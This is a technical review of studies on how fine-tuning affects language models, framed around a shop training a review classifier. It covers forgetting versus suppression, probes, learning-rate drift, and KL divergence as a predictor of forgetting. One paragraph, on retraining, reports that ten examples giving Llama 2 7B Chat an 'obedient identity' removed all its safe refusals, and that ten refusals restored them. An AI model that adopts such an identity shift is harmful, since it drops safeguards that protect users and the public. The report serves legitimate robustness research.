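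An intervention gives stronger evidence. Training only on a loss that made the context, response and outcome directions more parallel raised the share of sessions with inference to 43.2%. Accuracy on the first new word rose by 17 to 21 points when the loss covered the middle, upper or all layers, but by only 5 points for the lower layers, which could be chance. However, the loss used each trial's true context and response, so it also taught the model which trials belong together. Training with shuffled conditions would show how much the correct grouping matters, and patching the context direction would show whether the gain depends on it.

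### Fine-tuning against few-shot prompting on new data

Fine-tuned models can generalise as well as models given examples in the prompt when both are the same size. Early comparisons seemed to favour prompting, but many of them set a very large prompted model against a much smaller fine-tuned one. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods with 16 examples and the same OPT models, which had 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The out-of-distribution test contained sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely only on shared words. Fine-tuning scored 8 to 11 points higher on this test at 13 billion parameters, and the two methods were about level at 30 billion, though results varied widely between runs.

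Later studies found that the answer depends on what is new in the test data. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on strings from artificial languages, which no model could have seen in pretraining. The models had to give valid strings a higher probability than strings with one error. Fine-tuning was usually better on new strings from the same language, and every model became almost perfect with enough examples, such as 512. When the grammar rules changed, fine-tuning and in-context learning performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. This shift differs from the shop's because changing the grammar changes which answers are correct, while the difference between praise and complaint is much the same for kettles and books. On ordinary sentence pairs, Ghosh and colleagues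 found, as the 2023 study did, that fine-tuning generalised better.

Few-shot prompting has a clear advantage over fine-tuning when a model has to use facts in a new way. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of fictional celebrities, either as training data or in the prompt. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right when the data was in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, with accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had appeared as answers during training, which is a clear case of structure fitted to the form of the training set.

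However, fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed statements when the facts belonged to a larger, consistent body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues also had a model write out reversals and other inferences with the data in its prompt, then added these to the training set. This closed the gap and sometimes put fine-tuning ahead. They tested only one model, mostly on nonsense words.

These results give no general reason to prefer prompting over fine-tuning for sorting reviews. Janapati and Ji report 94.4% on film-review sentiment after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and 83.2% with ten examples in the prompt, though the larger number of examples gave fine-tuning an advantage.

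### Checks to run

The shop can first compute the ratio of between-label to within-label distances for equal numbers of training and held-out reviews, in both the base and fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning raises the ratio much more for the training reviews than for the held-out ones, much of the new structure is fitted to the training set. Reviews of the same product should all go into one set, or the held-out reviews may be too similar to the training ones.

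Another adapter is then trained on the same reviews with shuffled labels until it reaches similar training accuracy, which it can do only by memorising. If this model also separates held-out reviews by their true labels, that separation can't come from learning the true labels.

The shop can use a second dataset for the same task to test whether the structure extends beyond kitchen products. For the model before and after fine-tuning, it trains a linear classifier on the activations for kitchen reviews and tests it on the activations for book reviews. If accuracy on book reviews rises after fine-tuning, the direction that separates the labels has become more general. A small labelled set may be enough to choose between checkpoints. Mosbach and colleagues found that scores on 50 out-of-distribution examples correlated at 0.99 with scores on the full test set. The final accuracy estimate needs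 examples that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

The last check is a causal patch. The shop finds the most changed directions on its training reviews, then patches them into the base model for held-out kitchen and book reviews. As controls, it patches in values from reviews with the opposite label and from reviews with the same label. If the patched model's answers match the label of the review that supplied the values, the directions carry sentiment. A failed patch is harder to interpret. Todd and colleagues changed only an early layer, so the layers after the patch were identical in both models. If the shop's adapter changes every layer, the base model's later layers may be unable to use the patched activations. The shop should then also patch the base model's values into the fine-tuned model to see whether the gain disappears.

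## Telling lost representations from suppressed behaviour

A fine-tuned model can stop performing a task even though its activations still contain the information the task requires. This may have happened to Nimble-9B, which recognised far fewer neutral news sentences than its base model. A different prompt or a little retraining may restore an ability that fine-tuning has only suppressed, but if the underlying representation is gone, developers have to return to the base model or teach the ability again.

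Suppose the base model could reply to customers in French, but after fine-tuning on English reviews it always replies in English. Four tests can help show whether it still represents French internally, but a positive or negative result from any of them can be misleading.

| Test | Example | Success could also mean | Failure could also mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Train a classifier on the activations for French reviews | The probe used features that other tasks also need | The information is there, but a linear classifier can't read it |
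| Different prompt | Write the whole prompt in French | The prompt supplied part of the answer | Nobody found the right prompt |
| Old material as context | Ask in English whether a French review is positive | A few familiar words were enough | The model has the information but can't apply it to this question |
| Retraining | Train briefly on French replies and count the steps | The retraining taught the ability anew | Undoing the suppression takes many steps |

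### Linear probes on old tasks

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, train one linear classifier on old-task activations before the model is trained on a new task and another afterwards. They call the drop in accuracy between the two "representation forgetting". The second classifier is needed because an old head can fail on activations that still separate the labels, as in the four-point example.

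They tested this on a small image network that learned CIFAR-10 in two halves. After it learned the second half, its accuracy on the first fell from 85% to 64%. Probe accuracy fell less, from 85.8% to 80.1% in the last block, and changed by less than 1.3 points in earlier blocks. The CKA between the old and new activations in the last block was just 0.22. In a second type of network it was 0.66, yet the probe lost about as much accuracy (6.1 points), so CKA was a poor guide to how much usable information was lost.

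Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023) found a similar pattern in language models. In *Learn or Recall?*, they trained models on 15 sets of customer requests in turn, each with new categories. The models' own accuracy over all the categories fell from about 98% to 10%, while probe accuracy hardly dropped after the second set. The researchers traced the failure to the head, whose vectors for old categories had moved away from the matching activations. But models that started from random weights also reached high probe accuracy on this easy task, so high probe accuracy doesn't prove that knowledge from pretraining survived.

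Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, object that a small drop can hide a large loss. They divide the drop by what the network gained when it learned the task:

$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{\text{accuracy just after learning} - \text{accuracy now}}{\text{accuracy just after learning} - \text{accuracy just before}}$$

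If a probe scores 60% before a network learns a task, 70% just after and 61% after it has learned later tasks, the nine-point drop is 90% of what training on the task added. In an image network trained on 19 tasks in turn, the probe lost about as large a share of its gain as the network's output head did, except on the first few tasks. To examine the exceptions, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. By the end, probes for that task worked almost equally well in both networks, so the features that seemed to have survived were ones the network could also have learned from the other tasks.

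These networks started from random weights. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) found that pretrained image networks lost almost no probe accuracy over a sequence of tasks, even when training included very few old examples. Pretrained features serve many tasks, which may be why they last.

The best control for a probe is a model that never learned the ability. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) built such controls for image networks that were supposed to have had one class removed, by training ten networks from scratch without that class. One removal method, SCRUB, matched the retrained networks' 0% accuracy on the class, but the representations it left for images of that class had a CKA similarity of only 0.52 with those of the retrained networks, compared with 0.80 between retrained networks. The shop can't pretrain a language model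 without French, but it can run the same probe on the base model and on a copy with random weights to get an upper and a lower reference point.

### Different prompts and brief retraining

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) suggests why a different prompt might recover an ability that seems lost after fine-tuning. In the paper's account, a model infers its task from the prompt, and fine-tuning biases that inference towards the new task. A prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data can then bring back the old ability. If it does, that is strong evidence that the ability was suppressed rather than lost, because changing the prompt doesn't change the weights.

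A prompt that fails to restore a behaviour is much weaker evidence about a model's representations than one that succeeds. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, used LoRA to train Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 579 of its own correct maths solutions, about eight times each. Twenty further updates on everyday instructions, at a high learning rate, cut its accuracy on other maths problems from 95.4% to 59.3%, even when each response had to begin in reasoning mode. Adding "Wait" whenever the model stopped too early recovered only 41% of what it had lost relative to a comparison model. Sheikh classed this as lost competence, using a criterion set in advance.

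Retraining reversed that conclusion, as five updates on 160 new maths solutions closed 98% of the gap. Twenty updates on general chat responses closed it just as well. These responses showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no maths, so the retraining wasn't simply teaching maths again. However, LoRA never changes the base weights, which may make recovery easier than after full fine-tuning.

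Retraining gives the most convincing evidence that knowledge survived fine-tuning when the retraining data doesn't contain that knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people. They then trained it to answer questions about people in those biographies, and after that about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

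To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining could restore the habit of answering but not the missing facts. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models taken from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the model at the end. They call this spurious forgetting, meaning that the model had lost its alignment to the task but kept the underlying knowledge.

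Their second example uses as little data as the shop might. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat for ten passes over ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity cut its rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Ten passes over ten refusals then restored the rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of retention, because the refusals demonstrate the behaviour being tested. Using the same ten refusals to fine-tune a model without safety training would show how much safe behaviour they produce by themselves.

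### A grammar with deleted rules

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) closely track both the behaviour and the representation over a long training run, which none of the studies above does. They use an artificial language whose rules they know completely.

Each sequence starts from one symbol, which expands into two. Each of those expands into two more, and after four levels there are 16 tokens. There are 24 symbols, and in the main experiment each has six possible expansions at every level, which work like synonyms. No pair of symbols can come from two different parents, so every sequence has exactly one tree. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences.

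The researchers trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token, using a million batches of 128 new sequences. They then deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. The training changed all the weights, included no old data and had no explicit penalty for using deleted rules. Four measures tracked what happened:

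- **Generation.** The model writes 8,192 sequences, and the researchers count how often each level uses a deleted rule. The rate starts at about 50%.
- **Representation.** They take a sequence $x$ and make a copy $x'$ in which a deleted synonym replaces one expansion. The similarity is $q = \tfrac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(x')]$, where $\hat h$ is the final activation at the second-to-last token with each of its $d$ coordinates standardised. It is close to 1 if the model treats the two expansions as equivalent. Replacing the symbol with a different one gives the reference level for inputs that differ in meaning.
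- **Linear probe.** A classifier learns to identify a symbol from sequences with only kept rules, and the test sequences write that symbol with a deleted rule. The probe can't learn the deleted rules during its own training.
- **Use as context.** The model predicts the last token of a sequence in which the branch leading to that token uses kept rules and everything else uses deleted ones.

The model soon produced almost no deleted rules at any level. But $q$ stayed close to 1, and the model still predicted almost as well as possible from contexts full of deleted rules. $q$ fell towards the reference level only after orders of magnitude more training. Predictions from deleted-rule contexts got worse over the same period, so the model was also losing the ability to use those rules. The fall in $q$ alone would not have shown this, because deleted expansions could have gained distinct activations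 without any loss of information.

The experiment also shows how prompting and retraining can mislead. Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, and let it continue. During the long period when the representations were intact, the second half usually fitted the first but almost always used kept rules. The model could still process the deleted rules but rarely wrote with them, so a test based only on prompting would have missed the retained knowledge.

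Relearning slowed well before the representations decayed, because the deleted rules kept becoming less probable and took longer to restore. Relearning speed alone would therefore have suggested that the representations were lost earlier than they were. It was still useful when compared with how fast a network trained from random weights learned the same rules. After relearning had slowed but before the representations decayed, the fine-tuned model relearned the upper three levels faster than the new network learned them. After the decay, it was faster only on the top level. This comparison used a single random seed.

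### Why the two losses depend differently on the learning rate

Suppression is fast because every batch of training data trains the model away from the deleted rules. Suppression time at level $\ell$ grows roughly as $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$, where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of expansions that remain. With three remaining, suppression takes about five times as long at the top level as at the bottom. Rules higher in the tree have a weaker statistical link to any single token, so the first updates change them less. This explanation is incomplete, because a linearised version of the network (the kernel view) reproduced the timing only at the bottom level.

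Luo and colleagues argue that the representations decay for a different reason, which is random movement of the weights. The Adam optimiser rescales each update so that its size is about the learning rate $\eta$, however large the gradient is. If a weight's updates keep pointing the same way, it moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If their signs vary at random, most of the movement cancels and the weight moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. To move a distance $D$ therefore takes

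$$t_{\text{persistent}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Halving the learning rate doubles the time suppression takes and quadruples the time it takes to lose representations. If these took 100 and 10,000 steps, they would take 200 and 40,000 at half the rate. A lower rate also reduces random movement when the model learns the same amount. If learning the task takes $c/\eta$ steps, the random movement is about $\sqrt{c\,\eta}$, so halving the rate reduces it by about 29%.

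The first test of this argument used three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003. The generation curves coincided when plotted against $\eta t$, while the curves for $q$ and the linear probe coincided when plotted against $\eta^2 t$. Late in training, the curves for the distance of the weights from their pretrained values also coincided when plotted against $\eta^2 t$, and this distance grew roughly as $\sqrt{t}$.

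The second test changed the loss so that it ignored any wrong token whose score was already more than 8 below the highest. The generation rate then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed exactly as before, so continued training against the deleted rules can't be the cause. The test doesn't isolate noise completely, because other parts of the average gradient could still move the weights.

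Earlier theory in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) predicts the same two stages for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. With learning rate $\eta$, the weights take about $1/\eta$ steps to reach a region of minimum loss, then drift along it over about $1/\eta^2$ steps.

If drifting weights cause the loss of the representation, restraining them should prevent it. Luo and colleagues added a pull that moves each weight a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the way back to its pretrained value at every step. Fine-tuning suppressed the behaviour just as quickly, but with a strong enough pull the probe stayed close to 100% accurate throughout.

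Ordinary weight decay had the opposite effect, because it pulls the weights towards zero and away from their pretrained values. The representations then decayed after about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, unless noise degraded them sooner. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, this is about a million steps, so weight decay matters little in a run as short as the shop's. The effect should reverse in LoRA, because shrinking the adapter to zero restores the base model.

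### French, Turkish and Python

In a test with natural language, Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, and then on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before step 100. After about step 100, the activations for coherent French sentences and for the same sentences with shuffled words became much more alike, so the model was losing its representation of French structure. By the end of the run, a relevant French context improved its predictions hardly more than an unrelated one did.

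Relearning followed the same pattern. When bilingual training resumed from step 100, the model relearned French almost immediately. When it resumed from step 1,000 or later, relearning took almost as long as teaching French to a model trained only on English. Results were similar for English and Turkish, which differ much more in structure than English and French do.

The same order of events therefore occurs outside the artificial grammar, but the cause may be different. The learning-rate test covered only the grammar, and in the bilingual model English training might overwrite French systematically. Each language also had only one fine-tuning run.

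The results for larger pretrained models are limited. The researchers trained the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on Python files rewritten to use a single style of indentation or text formatting. The old style disappeared from the output before its representation changed, but only in some cases.

### A small set seen many times

The shop's three passes over 500 reviews, in batches of 16, come to about 94 steps. This count isn't comparable to the similar number of steps after which the bilingual model began to lose French, because that model was tiny, all its weights were trainable, and each of its batches contained about 33,000 tokens, more than the shop's entire training set.

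A more basic difference is that Luo and colleagues drew new data at every step. Repeating the same reviews could slow the drift or speed it up. Once the model fits every review, the gradients shrink and less noise accumulates, although Adam partly offsets this by rescaling small gradients. Lanzillotta and colleagues analyse training that continues after the loss on a fixed set has reached zero. In their theory, whatever remains of an old class's average activation then stays constant unless weight decay is used, which multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. But the quirks of 500 particular reviews push the weights the same way on every pass, and that part of the movement would grow in proportion to the number of steps, faster than the part caused by random noise.

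Experiments on repetition have mostly measured behaviour, and their results conflict. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B for 128 passes over 400 long worked solutions. The model scored 12 to 26 points higher on reasoning tests than when trained for one pass over 51,200 solutions, with no additional forgetting. By contrast, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that in one case Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight, though scores on some other tasks stayed flat.

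Such scores don't show whether the representations changed. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that old abilities dropped mostly on tests in which the model had to write an answer, and much less on other benchmarks. That fits suppression, but a model also has more ways to fail when it writes an answer, so those scores could fall first whether the representations were lost or the behaviour was suppressed. The shop can distinguish the two by saving several checkpoints and running a probe, a context test and the written-answer test on each.

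Repetition can also do damage that no test at the end of training detects. Sheikh's model, after eight passes over 579 solutions, was as accurate as one that had seen 4,480 different solutions once. One ordinary pass of instruction tuning then reduced its accuracy to 86.0%, while the other model stayed at 94.8%. A third model saw the same 579 problems equally often, but with a new solution each time, and was unharmed, so the repeated solutions caused the damage, not the small number of problems. Three passes did not cause this damage in the same model, even when the later training was harsher, but they did in some tests of larger models. If the shop later trains its adapter on other data, such as delivery complaints, it should retest how well the adapter sorts reviews.

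## Whether distance from the base model predicts forgetting

Drift, the distance between a fine-tuned model and its base, is easier to measure than forgetting. A team can compare the two models' activations or output probabilities on any text, but to measure forgetting it has to guess which old abilities are at risk and find tests for them. If models that drift further also forget more, a drift score could replace most of that work.

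Simple arithmetic shows why the two can come apart. Suppose the model's old answer leads its closest rival by $w \cdot h$. Here $h$ is the activation, and the readout $w$ is the difference between the head's vectors for the two answers. If fine-tuning moves the activation by $\delta$ and leaves the head alone, the lead changes by

$$w \cdot (h + \delta) - w \cdot h = w \cdot \delta$$

If the readout is $(1, 0)$ and the lead is 0.4, a drift of $(0, 5)$ leaves the lead unchanged, while a drift of $(-0.5, 0)$, a tenth as long, reduces it to $-0.1$ and changes the model's answer.

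A drift of length $\lVert \delta \rVert$ can change the lead by at most $\lVert w \rVert \lVert \delta \rVert$, so a very small drift is reassuring, but a large one may be harmless. In 1,152 dimensions, a drift in a random direction typically changes the lead by about 3% of that limit. But fine-tuning doesn't move activations at random, and the damage depends on whether the new task moves them in directions that affect the old answers.

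Training can also change the readout. If it adds $\Delta w$ to the readout, the lead changes by a further $\Delta w \cdot (h + \delta)$, which can be large even when the activation hasn't changed. For an activation in a middle layer, the readout is everything above that layer, and fine-tuning usually changes much of it.

### Supervised and reinforcement learning at equal accuracy

In some experiments, some measures of distance from the base model predict forgetting. The best-known evidence compares SFT with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes several answers to each question, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (September 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, using maths problems, science questions and calls to software tools. The SFT answers came from other sources, such as DeepSeek R1 for maths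 and GPT-4o for science. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks.

As RL improved accuracy on the new task, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses on those benchmarks. On the science questions, this trade-off looked much the same for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

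The researchers also ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through models with similar accuracy on the new task, and compared each model's representations with those of its base model. They used the version of CKA that counts only shared near neighbours. Similarity was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, so SFT, which caused more forgetting, also changed the representations of unrelated text more. But a comparison of two methods can't show whether the size of this change predicts how much a given model forgets.

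That question needs hundreds of training runs, so the researchers built a much smaller task. A three-layer network sees a handwritten digit and names a digit, and its answer counts as correct if it is odd or even like the one in the picture. For a picture of a 4, any even digit is correct. The network first learned this task together with recognising clothing, from 500 images of each. The researchers then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. They collected about 500 results per training method, including checkpoints, and fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each measure of change:

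| Measure of change | Variance in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of outputs, base model first | 96% |
| KL divergence of outputs, fine-tuned model first | 93% |
| Total variation between outputs | 80% |
| Euclidean distance between outputs | 56% |
| Activation distance | 52% to 55% |
| Weight change | 34% to 58% |

The output measures used only digit images, so the researchers could predict forgetting without showing the network any clothing images. Activation distance predicted forgetting less well because the same amount of drift came with different amounts of forgetting under different training methods. It could still be useful for comparing runs that use the same method.

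Euclidean distance between the two models' outputs predicted forgetting no better than activation distance did, so comparing outputs isn't enough by itself. KL divergence depends on the ratio between the two models' probabilities. If the base model gives a label a probability of 0.18 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.001, that label adds 0.93 to the divergence with the base model first, but only 0.03 to the squared Euclidean distance. This divergence is therefore high when fine-tuning has almost ruled out answers to which the base model gave substantial probability.

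In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variance in forgetting. The paper attributes the rest to noise in the estimates. However, the fit combines RL runs, which had low divergence and little forgetting, with SFT runs, which had more of both. A gap between the two groups can produce a good fit even if divergence predicts little within either group. Fitting the SFT runs separately would test this.

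### Correct answers that are close to the base model

The digit task shows why equally accurate models can differ so much in divergence. Suppose the base network, given a picture of a 4, assigns each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. One of the SFT datasets labelled every even digit 0. A network that fits this dataset perfectly puts all its probability on 0, and its KL divergence from the base is 1.71. A network that gives each even label 0.2 is just as accurate, but its divergence is 0.11.

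The researchers used this idea to construct training labels. For each image, they calculated the fully accurate distribution closest to the base model's and drew labels from it. SFT on these labels forgot less than RL. (The paper's formula puts the base model first, which makes the divergence infinite for any distribution that excludes a label to which the base model gives nonzero probability. If the order is reversed, the closest accurate distribution is the base model's probabilities for the correct labels, rescaled to add up to one.) SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. In this task, RL's advantage came from the answers it trained on, and SFT could gain the same advantage by training on those answers.

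RL tends to find solutions close to the starting model because it trains on answers sampled from the model itself, and it reinforces correct answers roughly in proportion to how often the model already gives them. For right-or-wrong rewards, the paper proves that an idealised version of RL converges to the accurate solution with the smallest divergence from the starting model.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested which part of RL limits forgetting in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model raised accuracy by 11.1 points but lowered the average score on other tasks by 38.5 points. RL raised accuracy by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing RL's usual penalty on divergence from the base model made little difference in most cases. A simpler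 RL algorithm learned less but, on most tasks, also forgot little.

The remaining difference was on-policy data, meaning answers the model generates in its current state. SFT on correct answers the model had generated before training still caused severe forgetting, but generating new ones at the start of each pass largely prevented it.

This complicates the lesson from the digit task. *RL's Razor* proves that keeping only the base model's correct answers amounts to sampling from the accurate distribution closest to the base, so SFT on such answers should have caused little forgetting. But Chen and colleagues kept at most five answers per question and trained on them twice, which probably taught the model those particular answers instead of the whole distribution. The fine-tuned models ended up far from their base in KL divergence, even though the training data was close to it.

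The shop has less to gain from on-policy data because each review has only one correct one-word answer, so any correct answer the model writes is identical to the label. The source of the answers would matter more if the shop also trained the model to explain its decisions, since many explanations can be correct.

### Where KL divergence gives the wrong ranking

Chen and colleagues also checked whether KL divergence predicted forgetting in their two smallest models, using 100 examples from each new task. In all six combinations of model and task, RL had both the lowest divergence and the least forgetting. The two kinds of SFT were harder to rank. In four of the six combinations, the one with the larger divergence forgot less:

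| Model and new task | Training answers from | KL divergence | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | The base model | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
| | The 70B model | 48.4 | 28.9 points |
| | RL | 4.1 | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic puzzles | The base model | 796.7 | 25.3 points |
| | The 70B model | 1,254.7 | 24.2 points |
| | RL | 70.6 | −0.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | The base model | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
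| | The 70B model | 9.2 | 11.9 points |
| | RL | 0.4 | 0.5 points |

Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variance. Part of the remaining variance comes from differences in scale between tasks. The arithmetic puzzles gave much larger divergences than MMLU, probably because differences add up over longer answers. RL on the puzzles gave Llama a divergence of 70.6 with no forgetting, while SFT on MMLU gave it a smaller divergence and almost 30 points of forgetting, so raw divergences from different tasks shouldn't be compared.

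Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, once with SFT and once with RL, in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, a study of attention heads. The RL model's outputs had the larger KL divergence from the base model's, yet it retained more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model.

To look for an internal explanation, they identified a circuit in each model, a set of attention heads that its answers depend on. They gave the model a chemistry question and an altered version with a different answer, then trained a mask to choose which heads would take their activations from the altered version. The mask had to change the model's answer while selecting as few heads as possible. The base model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 heads. The SFT model's circuit kept 52% of those 297 heads, and the RL model's circuit kept 68%.

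Some of that difference comes from the size of the circuits. The RL circuit had 296 heads and the SFT circuit had 265, so random selections of those sizes would keep 51% and 46% of the base circuit. RL's overlap was still 17 points above chance, compared with 6 for SFT. But all the circuits were for chemistry questions, the kind of task the models were trained on, so the overlap doesn't explain why the model kept its abilities in common sense or programming. Explaining that would require finding the circuits for those tasks.

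The result is also weak evidence against the KL account. The RL run started from the SFT model, so the study compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL, and the second round of training gave the outputs more opportunity to change. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks, while *RL's Razor* measured it on the new one. They also report that RL sometimes learned the new task less well, and they tested only one model, with 3 billion parameters. The study does show that outputs on old tasks can change more while accuracy falls less, as might happen if a model words its answers differently but still gets them right.

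Staying close to the base model doesn't always protect old abilities. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with RL on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both models improved at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

Their theory treats an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In an idealised limit, RL on maths removes the strategies with less support from the maths problems and keeps the base model's relative preferences among the rest. Suppose the base model uses strategy A on a coding question 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only C works. If maths training favours A and B equally over C, it removes C, and the shares of A and B become 67% and 33%. The fine-tuned model can no longer solve the question, yet the KL divergence with the fine-tuned model first is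 only 0.11 nats. With the base model first, the divergence grows without limit as C's share approaches zero, so that order is better for detecting lost strategies.

The same study suggests that forgetting under SFT depends on how well the training answers suit the model. After training on maths solutions from Qwen3-32B, the Gemma model got worse on every task outside maths, while the Qwen model improved on some knowledge and planning tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the closer match between the two Qwen models, but the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned, which could also contribute.

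### Drift without forgetting, and forgetting without drift

Activation distance can also rank training methods wrongly. In *DLLM-JEPA*, Nam (2026) fine-tuned diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text rather than predict the next token. Some runs added a loss that trained the model to use a lightly masked copy of a text to predict the average activation for a heavily masked copy. Nam averaged activations over the tokens in each of 100 Wikipedia passages, then measured drift as one minus the cosine between the averages before and after fine-tuning. Nam measured forgetting as the increase in the model's loss on Wikipedia text.

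The additional loss reduced forgetting by 43% to 58% on three tasks: school maths, writing regular expressions and writing Python code. On maths, the model forgot less even though its drift was 1.36 times as large as in ordinary fine-tuning.

Larger drift came with less forgetting on only one of the three tasks. On the other two, the drift was almost the same with and without the additional loss (ratios of 0.94 and 0.99). A gentler training schedule produced a ratio of 3.60 on maths, but neither model forgot anything, and both ended with a slightly lower loss on Wikipedia text than the base model.

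Within each method, drift still correlated with forgetting, at 0.94 across ten ordinary runs and 0.75 across ten runs with the additional loss. The difference between these correlations could be chance ($p = 0.16$). This matches the digit task, where activation distance followed a different curve for each training method. A drift score may help rank runs that differ only in settings such as the learning rate, but the ranking may fail when the loss changes.

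A model can also forget without any activation drift. Liang, Jin and colleagues proved this in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (October 2026) for a simple classifier with fixed activations, where training changes only the head. CKA between the base and fine-tuned representations would be exactly 1, but SFT can still make the model forget an earlier task, even when every training label is correct.

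The cause is the teacher's choice of words. Suppose "positive" and "good" are both correct answers for praise, and "negative" and "bad" are both correct for complaints. The head's vector for each word is the average for its class plus a style part $\beta$ specific to the word. The model picks the highest-scoring word, so it answers that a review is positive when

$$\Delta\alpha \cdot x + \max_{a \,\in\, \text{positive}} \beta_a \cdot x - \max_{a \,\in\, \text{negative}} \beta_a \cdot x > 0$$

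where $x$ is the activation and $\Delta\alpha$ is the difference between the two class averages. Let the first coordinate of $x$ be sentiment and the second be how much the text resembles a kitchen review. The correct rule uses only the first, so $\Delta\alpha = (1, 0)$. If the teacher always writes "positive" for praise but alternates between "negative" and "bad" for complaints, SFT might learn style parts of $(0, 0.2)$ for "positive", $(0, -0.2)$ for "good" and zero for the other two. A mild complaint at $(-0.3, 2)$ then scores $-0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1$, and the model calls it positive.

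RL rewards "positive" and "good" equally. In the theory, a model that starts with no preference between them never learns one, and its accuracy on both tasks stays perfect. For SFT, Liang and colleagues prove that errors appear on both tasks if the teacher's preference is stronger for one class than for the other and the new texts have a typical topic (in the example, an average second coordinate that isn't zero). If the training steps are small enough, the errors eventually disappear as training continues. The proof covers only one-word answers and fixed activations, so it shows that this kind of forgetting can happen but doesn't show how common it is in language models. If the employee always uses the same word for each class, the shop's labels don't meet the first condition, which is a good reason to keep the labels consistent.

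### New facts that resemble old ones

The studies so far mostly measure forgetting as an average over benchmarks. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured it one fact at a time, which can help identify the old answers at risk. They used questions such as which country a city is in. To find out which questions Qwen 2.5 1.5B could already answer correctly, they asked each one 20 times with different solved examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was consistently right and as unknown if it was never right.

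They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other known facts that weren't in the training set:

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| All weights, known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward blocks only, known and new facts | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention blocks only, known and new facts | 1.0% | 93.1% |
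| All weights with self-distillation, known and new facts | 93.4% | 90.8% |

During the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on held-out facts rose to 93%. It then began to learn the new facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. When training contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high throughout, so learning the format did not cause the forgetting.

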